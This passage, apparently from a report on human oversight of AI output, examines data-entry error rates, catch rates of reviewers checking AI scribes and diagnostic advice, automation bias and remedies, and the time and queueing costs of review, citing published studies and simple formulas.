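Even a low error rate per field can leave many records with errors. If errors are independent, the chance that a record contains at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the error rate per field and *n* is the number of fields. At the single-entry rate of 0.29%, about 3.4% of 12-field records and 25% of 100-field records would contain an error. Double entry lowers these figures to about 1.7% and 13%. The real shares would probably be lower because typing errors tend to cluster, as they did in the Tamil Nadu survey.

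By the same reasoning, retyping would add to an AI system's own errors. If a model extracted 99% of fields correctly and a clerk retyped every field at the single-entry error rate, about 1.3% of fields would be wrong instead of 1%, and the share of 12-field documents with an error would rise from about 11% to 14%. If the clerk copied as inaccurately as the Melbourne nurses, nearly 14% of fields would be wrong, and improving the model would prevent very few of those errors.

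Whether these errors matter depends on how people use the data. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* (Vlaminck, Cools et al., 2020) examined four trials of albendazole, a drug for intestinal worms, in Brazil, Ethiopia, Laos and Tanzania. Technicians counted worm eggs in stool samples and wrote the counts on paper. Two clerks independently typed in the counts, and the team checked every disagreement against the paper form.

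The clerks made 201 errors in 28,980 entries, or 0.69%. Error rates ranged from 0.18% in Brazil and Ethiopia to 1.38% in Tanzania, where more children were infected and the clerks had fewer zeros to type. Correcting the errors changed the estimated share of children infected by at most about one percentage point. The drug's effectiveness against each worm stayed in the same World Health Organization category whichever clerk's data the team used.

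One result did change considerably. In Laos, the drug reduced whipworm eggs by 40.5% in the corrected data but by 49.0% in one clerk's version. (The paper's text assigns this difference to Tanzania, but its results table shows it in Laos.) Both figures put the drug in the same category, but Vlaminck and colleagues note that a gap of this size would matter when testing a new treatment. They still recommend double entry, since it took little time.

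The trials are good evidence that occasional typing errors need not distort an average. They are less reassuring about AI outputs that each take effect separately. One mistyped egg count among thousands can have little effect on a trial's average, but a mistyped dose can harm the patient who receives it even if every other patient's dose is correct.

### A single wrong number

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Estrada (2025) reports in *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* that a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction before processing both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment posted, and the bank reversed the payment several hours later.

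The figures come from a *Financial Times* report. Citigroup confirmed it had made an "inputting error" between two of its own ledger accounts but did not confirm the amount. It said it could not have executed a payment of that size and other controls would have stopped any money leaving the bank. The case is therefore better evidence of weak checking than of financial loss. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) reports that the bank had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, down from 13 the year before. In a near miss, the bank processes the wrong amount but can recover the money.

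A second person did not help in this case, though one failure is little evidence of how often reviewers catch mistakes. The third employee caught the error by looking at different information, the account balances. Software could also have rejected the entry, since the amount was more than one and a half times the combined value of all the companies in the S&P 500 share index. A limit on the amount is simple to set, but it would not stop somebody paying $820 instead of $280.

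Plausible mistakes are harder to block. In *Juno v Amare*, a case summarised by Ghaith and colleagues, an outside transcription service typed 80 units of insulin instead of 8 in a patient's discharge summary. The patient died, and a court awarded the family $140 million. Because insulin needs vary greatly between patients, a general dose limit might not have caught the mistake. Comparing the dose with the patient's previous one would have been more likely to catch it.

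Ghaith and colleagues list the case among errors in interpreting dictated speech, so the typist may have misheard the dose rather than hit the wrong key. Direct transfer would help only if the correct dose already existed in electronic form. An AI scribe might also transcribe the same word incorrectly.

### Infusion pumps that need no typing

Hospitals have gone furthest in replacing this kind of typing on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate. A nurse programming a pump by hand copies the drug, its concentration and the dose or rate from the order. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* (Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat, 2023) describes an alternative in which the nurse scans a barcode and the health record sends the order to the pump after a pharmacist has approved it. The nurse then checks and accepts the settings on the pump's screen.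 The pump later sends the infusion data back to the record, where a clinician reviews it.

This arrangement removes about 86% of the keystrokes but still includes human review. It is a form of review followed by direct transfer, in which the prescriber and pharmacist judge the order first and the nurse makes a last check at the bedside.

Parkview Health, a group of 11 hospitals in the American Midwest, tracked its pumps before and after making the connection. Manual overrides fell from 2.6% to 0.36%, and edits by nurses fell from 1.27 to 0.18 per 100 pump programs. Giuliano and colleagues, two of whom worked for Parkview, also report fewer medication errors. But during the same period the hospitals were training nurses, updating the pumps' drug lists and paying a specialist nurse to follow up problems, so a before–after comparison cannot separate the effect of the connection from the effects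 of these other measures.

The wider evidence has the same weakness. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis* (Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau et al., 2026) reviewed research on connected pumps to test AI tools for systematic reviews. It found only five eligible studies, all of which compared hospitals before and after the change without a control group. The studies reported fewer medication errors of certain kinds and more complete records, but the reviewers rated every study at serious risk of bias because other changes in the hospitals could have produced the improvement. Most outcomes also concerned how staff used the pumps rather than whether patients fared better.

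Filling in the pump settings automatically very likely reduces programming mistakes, because the nurse has far fewer chances to make one. The size of the benefit and its effect on patients are much less certain. Parkview's nurses still program pumps by hand during resuscitations, some other procedures and system outages, and they had to do so more often when a software upgrade stopped the infusion rate from reaching the pumps.

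### Whether retyping makes people read

Manual entry may force people to notice what they are entering, which is the best argument for keeping some of it. A medicines manager at an American hospital told Heeney and colleagues that with a connected pump, the nurse only needs to click "I accept". Someone who has to find the drug in a list, choose the concentration and type the rate must at least look at each item, and may be more likely than someone clicking a button to realise that the order itself is wrong.

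A hospital pharmacist in Britain was also concerned, in the same interviews, that doctors and nurses talk to each other less now that information appears on the screen, which gives junior staff fewer chances to ask why a patient is getting a particular drug. Copying or passing on information by hand can create those chances, even if nobody designed it as a check.

However, Bainbridge observed that plant operators could write down readings without taking them in. In the intensive care study, nurses apparently repeated some of the technicians' errors, which also suggests that people can copy without thinking. But most of these errors were small, and a nurse could hardly have noticed that a glucose reading was off by 4 mg/dL. A fairer test would use errors that a competent reader ought to notice.

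Pump logs offer some indirect evidence. Waterson, Al-Jaber and colleagues (2020), in *Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors*, examined a year of records from a large hospital in Riyadh whose pumps were not connected to the health record. Staff started just over a million infusions from the pumps' drug lists. They cancelled 10,017 after selecting the wrong drug, often one with a similar name, and 8,533 after selecting the wrong dose. On average, they cancelled about 27 seconds after the mistake.

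People who enter information by hand catch many of their own slips. But direct transfer would have prevented most of these slips, so catching them is not a reason to keep manual entry. The logs contain only the mistakes that staff cancelled, not those that reached patients, and they don't show whether staff noticed errors in the doctors' orders. The hospital also required two nurses to check high-risk drugs, so a colleague may have caught some of the mistakes. The lead author worked for the company that makes the pumps.

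An earlier simulation described by Waterson and colleagues comes closer to testing the claim. Nurses received an order that did not match the identity on a mannequin's wristband. Those using a traditional pump corrected the mismatch 46% of the time, compared with 88% for those using a pump with a barcode reader. The barcode pump was not connected to the record and could not detect the mismatch, but it required nurses to verify the patient's identity. The result suggests that people catch more mismatches when a step makes them compare two things than when they are left to notice a problem while programming the pump.

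To test retyping directly on AI output, researchers would plant errors in a set of drafts or extracted figures and randomly assign staff either to retype each item or to accept it with a click. They would need to count both the planted errors that staff caught and the new ones they introduced, because retyping improves accuracy only if it helps people catch more errors than it adds.

Suppose a share *e* of the AI's outputs is wrong, retyping adds errors at rate *p*, and people who retype catch an additional share *g* of the AI's errors compared with people who click. Retyping then helps only if *e* × *g* is greater than about *p*. If the AI gets 1% of fields wrong and the typist makes errors at the single-entry rate of 0.29%, retyping would have to expose at least another 29% of the AI's errors. If the AI gets 5% wrong, another 6% would be enough. At the Melbourne nurses' error rate, even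 catching every AI error would not offset the copying errors unless the AI was wrong more than 13% of the time.

Retyping therefore becomes harder to justify as AI systems improve. Organisations can get the possible benefit without most of the risk if a person enters a few critical values from the source document, without seeing the AI's answer, and software compares the two. This is double entry, with the AI producing one of the entries. An error in either entry would show up as a mismatch unless both contained the same error. People often err when abstracting facts from medical records, so many mismatches would probably be the person's error, and someone would have to check the source before choosing which value to keep.

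## How many errors a final reviewer catches

Review is meant to remove an AI system's errors, whereas retyping mostly preserves them or adds more. How well review works depends mainly on the *catch rate*, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices and corrects, but also on how often the reviewer changes something that was already right.

Suppose a share *e* of the machine's outputs is wrong, the reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors, and the reviewer spoils a share *f* of the correct outputs. The share still wrong after review is then:

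residual error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If a model extracts 1,000 fields and gets 50 wrong, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors leaves 20. If the reviewer also spoils 0.5% of the 950 correct fields, that adds about five errors, so roughly 2.5% of fields are wrong instead of 5%. If a better model got only ten fields wrong, the same reviewer would leave four errors and again add about five, for a total of nine. Review improves accuracy only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the model's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of correct fields the reviewer spoils. If *c* and *f* stay the same, this condition becomes harder to meet as the model improves.

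Few organisations know either rate for their own reviewers. In *From authoring to editing*, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) point out that research on AI scribes in everyday use concentrates on time and workload. It does not measure whether clinicians catch the errors in the notes they sign. The available evidence comes from dictation software, an older technology, and from experiments in which researchers planted the errors.

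### The editor and the signer

Before AI scribes, many doctors dictated their notes to speech recognition software. A professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes dictated in 2016 at two American health systems through each of these stages. To find the errors, the researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared every version of the note with it.

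The software made 7.4 errors per 100 words. The rate fell to 0.4 after transcriptionists edited the text and to 0.3 after doctors signed it. The total number of errors fell from 8,161 to 461 and then to 328, so the transcriptionists removed about 94% of the errors they received, and the doctors removed about 29% of the rest.

Doctors did better on errors that could change a note's meaning enough to affect the patient's care. The editors cut these from 468 to 41, a reduction of 91%, and the doctors then cut the remaining 41 to 21, a reduction of 49%. All these percentages are net. If a doctor corrected ten errors and introduced two, the count fell by eight, so the study's counts don't give *c* and *f* separately.

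The comparison is also unfair to the doctors, who saw only the errors a professional had already missed. One doctor dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, "as needed", but those words were missing from the software's draft, the edited version and the signed note. Without them, the order still read as a normal prescription. By contrast, the software's raw output contained many errors that any attentive reader would question, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" where the doctor had said "serial".

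But the transcriptionist would have been better placed than the doctor to catch errors, even if both had faced the same ones. The transcriptionist's whole task was to correct the text against a recording, while the doctor had to fit the review around other work, often after the details had faded from memory. Half of the notes waited more than 23 hours for a signature after coming back from the transcriptionist, and one waited 146 days.

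Signers removed about 59% of the remaining errors from office notes, but only 16% from discharge summaries and 19% from operative notes. (The paper gives two counts of errors in the edited office notes, 239 and 128. The 59% is based on 128, because only that count fits the paper's total.) Signers removed about half of the clinically significant errors from each type of document.

Even people who do nothing but look for errors miss some. Two trained annotators independently marked up 33 of the notes and found 329 errors between them, but only 171 appeared on both lists. On average, each annotator found about three-quarters of the combined total. Most errors that only one annotator found were minor changes to ordinary English words.

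Later writers cite this study as evidence that review works. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, credits human review with reducing the share of notes containing a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is correct for the whole process, but transcriptionists had already cut the share to 14.7% before any doctor looked at the notes. An AI scribe normally sends its draft straight to the clinician, without review by a transcriptionist, who was the more effective of the two reviewers.

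### What a scribe leaves for the clinician to find

In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested five AI scribes on recordings of 14 simulated visits between December 2024 and February 2025. On average, the scribes omitted or misrecorded 26.3% of the key facts that clinical experts had listed beforehand for each note. The four commercial products averaged between 17% and 23%, and a free one averaged 46%.

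About three-quarters of the errors were omissions. For example, two of the scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. An average of three errors per visit could have caused moderate or severe harm, but the free product made a disproportionate share of the worst errors.

These percentages are not comparable with Zhou and colleagues' 7.4%, which counts errors per 100 words of dictation. A scribe has to select and summarise as well as transcribe, and one missing fact can matter more than dozens of wrong words. Only about a fifth of the scribes' transcription errors reached the finished note.

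Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that 31.3% of 565 notes from three newer commercial scribes contained at least one verified failure. Two of the three recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. Fox works for Composo, which uses software to evaluate AI output and so has a commercial interest in such findings.

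Both tests measured *e*, the machine's error rate, since no clinician reviewed the notes before the researchers scored them. Anderson and colleagues suspect that omissions are especially hard to correct because the clinician must remember the missing information without any reminder on the page.

A tired reader could mistake the most dangerous error in their test for ordinary medical caution. The doctor planned to immediately admit a patient with pneumonia and sepsis and start an intravenous antibiotic. The free scribe wrote that admission would be considered and that antibiotics would start only if tests confirmed an infection.

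### Experiments with planted errors

Biro and colleagues measured the catch rate directly by planting errors in AI drafts and counting how many doctors sent them. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes their 2025 simulation. Twenty primary-care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and could edit them before sending. Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelt a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

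At most 35% of the doctors caught any given error, and at least 52 of the 80 flawed drafts they reviewed in total went out uncorrected. For each flawed draft, between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent it without changing a word. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

A simulation with invented patients may make doctors less careful than they would be with their own. But four errors in 18 drafts is a high rate, and reviewers may look less carefully when errors are rarer. Doctors in practice can also ignore a draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts available to them. This low rate doesn't show that they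 caught errors, because people may discard a draft for its tone or because the message needs no reply.

Other experiments tested advice on diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers had actually chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

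When the rating was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right answer 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8%, and very experienced ones 45.5%. These are in effect catch rates. When the rating was right, the three groups agreed with it 79.7%, 81.3% and 82.3% of the time, so they replaced about 18% to 20% of correct ratings with wrong ones. This is one of the few studies that give a value for *f*.

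When 30% of the AI's ratings are wrong, the formula gives a residual error of 38% for the inexperienced readers, 36% for the moderately experienced and 29% for the very experienced. Only the very experienced readers did better than accepting every rating, by about one percentage point. Mammogram ratings are partly subjective, so some of the apparent spoiling may be ordinary disagreement between experts. *f* should be much lower for someone checking a management fee against a contract.

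A randomised trial in 2025 tested whether doctors who knew about AI's weaknesses would resist bad advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free recommendations, and the other received some with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, specified that graders would not know which advice each physician had received.

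The result shows that a course of that length does not fully protect doctors from being misled by flawed advice. It does not show that the course was useless, because there was no untrained group for comparison. The score also does not directly measure the share of errors doctors catch, since doctors who never looked at the flawed advice could also lose marks.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports more encouraging results from a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical AI system. General cardiologists found clinically significant invented content in 6.5% of its responses, and the paper concludes that cardiologists identify such content most of the time. Cardiologists and AI together made fewer errors overall. But if the 6.5% figure came from the cardiologists' own reports, it leaves out any invented content they missed.

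In routine care, electrocardiogram machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, have long printed a diagnosis next to the trace. *Black Box Warning* cites research in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases and evidently rejected it in the rest.

| Reviewers | Output they reviewed | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
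| Transcriptionists | Speech recognition drafts | 94% of all errors, net |
| Signing doctors | The same notes after editing | 29% of remaining errors, net |
| Primary-care doctors | AI-drafted messages to patients | At most 35% for each planted error |
| Radiologists | Supposed AI ratings of mammograms | 20% to 46%, rising with experience |
| Clinicians in practice | Automated readings of atrial fibrillation | About 75% |

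The table does not support a single catch rate. The transcriptionists and the clinicians reading heart traces did best, and both could compare the output with its source. The radiologists could also see the source, but a mammogram rating is harder to settle by looking. Reviewers therefore seem to need both access to the source and an output they can verify against it.

### Why reviewers miss errors

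Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. The term covers several causes, and a remedy for one may do little about another.

Reviewers miss errors partly because errors are rare. After a dozen good drafts, a reader expects the next one to be good too. Biro and colleagues suspect that the good drafts in their simulation lowered the doctors' vigilance, the same problem Bainbridge identified in control rooms.

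Expecting a draft to be accurate can make a reviewer check less, even a reviewer that cannot get bored. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had one AI model review drafts written by another, with a stated penalty for each lookup. In 40 paired drafts with a true error rate of 30%, the reviewer did about seven fewer lookups per draft when the researchers told it the rate was 3%. People may respond similarly to a tool's reputation, but the experiment did not test human reviewers.

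Fluent writing may also make readers less alert to errors. Speech recognition mistakes were often obvious nonsense, whereas a language model's mistakes appear in good prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that confident language makes automation bias more likely but found no study that had tested this directly. Raka and colleagues add that writing a note requires people to decide what matters and how it fits together. Someone reading a finished note can skip that work without noticing.

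A reviewer who sees only the output cannot detect some kinds of error. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) distinguishes two kinds in AI-drafted legal documents. A lawyer can look up an invented citation, but nothing on the page shows that the draft has overlooked the controlling case, so the lawyer can find that omission only by redoing the research. The paper concludes that reviewing the output cannot satisfy a lawyer's duty, even in principle.

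That argument is strongest where the reviewer has no independent knowledge. Fox and colleagues note that the doctors in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as factual errors, possibly because doctors know from their training what a reply about a swollen leg should mention. A clerk who receives twelve fields extracted from a contract, but not the contract itself, has no such knowledge.

*Counting the Bandages* measured how much access to the source matters, again with an AI reviewer. The reviewer caught none of the 25 flawed drafts with no lookups, 32% with one lookup per draft, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. Human reviewers may miss errors partly because of the interface. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) argues that people who approve AI-written code can appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence they needed.

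Many reviewers have too little time. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, complex tasks and time pressure among the conditions that make automation bias more likely.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

The best-known example of reviewers having too little time to check claims comes from Cigna, an American insurer. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna used software to pick out claims for tests or procedures that it did not cover for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal records, they refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

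Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that its doctors turned down claims without examining them, and said it built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 decisions take only about 100 hours. If that average is accurate, the doctors cannot have opened many patients' files, and without a file they would have missed any error that could be found only there. The software compared codes and was not a language model, and the figures do not include how many denials were wrong.

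Another reviewer who reads the same output under the same time pressure as the first is likely to miss the same errors. Adding one would therefore probably achieve little, as Citigroup's second checker showed.

### Which remedies have evidence

The remedy with the best direct evidence is a warning on each case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They evaluated six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a score and a red, amber or green signal, which the researchers derived from three other AI models.

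The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small. The design cannot separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from the effect of the signal for each case. A signal based on other models helps only if those models do not share the error, and a false green light could make a reviewer less careful than having no signal.

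There is weaker evidence that showing the source beside the output helps reviewers, although the reasoning is strong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more often when its output is harder to verify, so linking each extracted fee to the clause it came from should help. The high catch rates of transcriptionists and of clinicians reading heart traces are consistent with this, but those studies did not compare reviewers with and without the source.

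An explanation from the AI is a poor substitute for the source because it gives the reader nothing independent to check the AI's output against. The same review supports Green's point that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

In the mammogram study, wrong AI ratings apparently led readers away from answers they could have reached alone. Asking for a person's judgement before showing them the AI's answer would address this problem, but Dratsch and colleagues did not test that order, so their results support this explanation of the errors more than they support the remedy. The remedy is also practical only for short answers. A radiologist can record a rating in advance, and a clerk can enter a fee before seeing the model's figure, but a doctor who had already written the note would have no use for the AI's draft.

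For longer documents, a reviewer could instead work from a list of facts that the output should contain. Fox and colleagues tested this on AI reviewers. When they asked an AI model to check a note against the transcript for problems, it was much better at spotting added or altered facts than missing ones, for which it did little better than guessing. Results improved when the model listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. The better of two versions flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones.

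That still leaves most omissions undetected, and nobody in the study gave a clinician such a list. A list is likely to help people too, because they could check whether each fact is present instead of asking whether anything is missing. Software could prepare the list, but the reviewer might then miss any fact it left out.

Another way to prepare a human reviewer is to combine the findings of several AI reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which matter because a person who has to dismiss a long list of them will soon stop reading the list carefully.

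There is little experimental evidence that lighter workloads, an obvious remedy, help reviewers catch more errors. Heavy workloads are linked to more automation bias, but none of these trials compared the catch rates of reviewers given more and less time per item. The dictation study comes closest because its transcriptionists had no competing duties, but they also had different skills and caught errors that were easier to find.

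Planted errors have proved useful for measuring review but have not yet been shown to improve it. Raka and colleagues propose that trainees correct AI notes containing known errors, estimate how many they caught, and compare that estimate with the actual number. They say their programme needs testing. The CIOMS suggestion to use simulated errors in a training environment rests on the same reasoning.

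An organisation can use the method to estimate its own catch rate if it plants enough errors. If reviewers catch 12 out of 20, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. With 200 planted errors and the same proportion caught, the interval narrows to roughly 53% to 67%. The test set should also contain correct outputs. Without them, the organisation learns nothing about *f*, and a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The planted errors should include omissions and plausible wrong values as well as obvious slips, in proportions close to those found in the AI system's output.

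## What checking and validation cost

Catching more errors usually takes more time, and many organisations adopt AI to save time. When a person reviews every output, the work grows with the number of outputs. Software that releases outputs without a reviewer needs *validation* instead, which means testing before use and after each change to show that the automated step does what it should. Much of that work takes the same amount of time however many outputs the software produces.

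An organisation that removes the reviewer stops paying to check each output and instead pays to validate the system up front and again at each update. An organisation that keeps the reviewer still needs some validation, because an interface can drop a field from a correct record after the reviewer has approved it.

### When AI help saves time

AI help saves time on a task only if checking and repairing the output takes less time than doing the task by hand. Suppose checking takes time *k*, a share *e* of outputs is wrong, repairing a wrong one takes time *r*, and doing the task by hand takes time *h*. The break-even condition is:

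*k* + *er* < *h*

Any time a person spends instructing the AI also belongs on the left-hand side.

Field extraction can easily meet this condition. Suppose a clerk needs three minutes to find a management fee in an offering document and enter it by hand. If the software shows its answer beside the relevant clause, checking might take 20 seconds. If 5% of answers are wrong and each of those takes three minutes to fix, checking and fixing average 29 seconds per fee. The clerk would still save time even if half the answers were wrong. But if the software doesn't show the clause, the clerk has to search the document for it, so checking takes about as long as extracting the fee by hand.

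Legal research is harder to check. Suppose a memo takes a lawyer four hours to write, and an AI draft takes three hours to check because the lawyer has to redo much of the research. If 40% of drafts then need another three hours of repair, the average time per memo is 4.2 hours, which is longer than writing it without the draft.

Checking also adds work to AI-assisted literature reviews. Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025), in *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, interviewed eight academics who use AI in their research writing. The academics checked AI-suggested papers against the original PDFs, and one described pasting titles into Google Scholar to confirm that the papers existed. When they asked the AI to revise a passage, it sometimes moved a citation to a different claim or subtly changed the meaning, so they had to recheck text they had already checked. The interviews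 are too few to show how common this is, and they don't include how long the checking took.

A careless reviewer can make AI-assisted work look faster than it is. Someone who approves everything unread spends almost no time checking and none fixing errors, but the errors remain and may take someone else longer to fix later. A fair comparison of AI-assisted and manual work requires both to have about the same residual error.

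### Time saved by AI scribes

Randomised trials of AI scribes have found modest time savings. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes, Microsoft DAX or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users spent nearly 10% less time on documentation than physicians who wrote notes as usual, but reports no such reduction for DAX.

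According to HealthDay's *Background AI Scribe Can Help Doctors During Patient Visits*, documentation time fell by 41 seconds in the Nabla group and 18 seconds in the control group. If those figures are per note, as seems likely, the scribe saved about 23 seconds a note, or less than eight minutes over a day of 20 visits.

A trial in Wisconsin found a larger saving. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports that researchers randomly divided 66 clinicians into three waves of 22. Each wave started using the tool at a different time, so clinicians who were still waiting served as a comparison. Documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Clinicians also reported less exhaustion, which may matter more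 to them than the time saved.

Studies without a comparison group can exaggerate the benefit. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* cites a study of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users' time per note fell by 30 seconds, from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes. Non-users' time also fell by 18 seconds, from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes, so the scribe might explain only about 12 seconds of the saving.

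Results from non-randomised comparisons vary. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* found a modest reduction among more than 1,800 scribe users compared with 6,770 other clinicians. In Stanford's emergency department, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that documentation took 72.6 seconds (28%) less per visit with a scribe. Physicians chose which visits to use the scribe for, which could explain part of the difference, although the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were.

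The largest time saving comes from a simulation. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation took up 36.3% of a simulated primary-care visit without an AI scribe and 11.2% with one. Visits were also shorter on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

On average, clinicians who use scribes seem to save a little time overall. It is less clear whether they also catch the scribe's errors. Consultant360 reports no loss of note quality in the Wisconsin trial, but note quality doesn't measure how many errors clinicians catch. A clinician can save 23 seconds by typing less or by reading less carefully, and total time alone doesn't show which happened.

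### The novelty bottleneck

If checking and repair limit the time people save, better AI might eventually remove the limit. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that it mostly won't. Liang's model treats a task as a series of *E* small decisions. A share *ν* of them are novel, meaning that the AI cannot reliably predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. People also have to verify the output, correct mistakes, and break the task into pieces the AI can handle. If these three jobs cost *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ per decision, total human effort is:

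*H* = (*ν* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃)*E*

A better AI reduces the amount in brackets. But unless all four terms reach zero, a task twice as large still takes twice as much human effort.

The model rests on five assumptions:

- Decisions are roughly independent of one another.
- Each decision is either novel or routine.
- Verification requires inspecting output in proportion to its size.
- The person already knows what they want.
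- The AI does not learn during the task.

Liang acknowledges that the proportional relationship follows almost directly from these assumptions, so the model does more to show what would have to change than to prove that human effort must keep growing.

Liang also simulated the model, counting one unit as the effort a decision takes without AI. In the main runs, the AI got 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones right, checking took 0.05 units per decision, and correcting an error took 2. Human effort averaged 0.38 units per decision when 10% of decisions were novel, 0.84 when 30% were, and 1.99 when 80% were. With those settings, AI help stops saving effort once about 37% of decisions are novel. When 30% of decisions were novel, a more capable AI that could correct most of its own errors reduced human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units. Liang chose the effort values for checking and correction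 and did not measure them in real work.

Liang's main evidence includes a 2025 randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet believed it had made them 20% faster. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. The developers' misjudgement is still a good reason to time the work instead of asking people whether AI helps.

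The assumption about verification looks the weakest. Liang notes that automated tests can check some kinds of output, such as code, with little human effort. Sampling also keeps the work of checking from growing in step with the size of the batch. If an organisation inspects 299 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the batch is wrong, whether the batch contains 10,000 outputs or a million. However, sampling leaves most individual errors in place, so it is a poor substitute for full review where a single error could kill someone.

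### How a queue forms

Even when AI saves time on each task, outputs can arrive faster than people can review them. A reviewer who needs five minutes per item can handle 12 an hour. Items start to wait well before arrivals reach that rate, because they come at irregular intervals and the reviewer can't use quiet spells to get ahead on items that arrive together later.

The simplest queue model assumes one reviewer, random arrivals, and checking times that vary randomly around an average. If *λ* items arrive per hour and the reviewer can handle *μ* per hour, the average wait before review, in hours, is:

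*λ* / (*μ*(*μ* − *λ*))

The average wait is 20 minutes at 9.6 arrivals an hour and 95 minutes at 11.4, so an increase of less than a fifth in arrivals makes the wait nearly five times as long. The queue grows without limit above 12 arrivals an hour. At 14, for example, the reviewer falls behind by 16 items over an eight-hour day.

Selective release shortens the queue by sending fewer items to the reviewer. Suppose software releases 80% of the 11.4 items automatically and the reviewer spends 15 minutes on each of the rest, since exceptions are harder. The average wait then falls from 95 minutes to about 20, if no more than a fifth of outputs need human review.

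The reviewer can also shorten the queue by reading faster. Spending two and a half minutes per item instead of five would cut the 95-minute wait to just over two minutes. The benefit of skimming is visible immediately, but the errors the reviewer misses may not be discovered for months.

### A company that doubled its output

Software companies keep detailed records of review, so researchers can study what happens when AI speeds up production. Developers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which others can review before someone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one medium-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer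 within a year.

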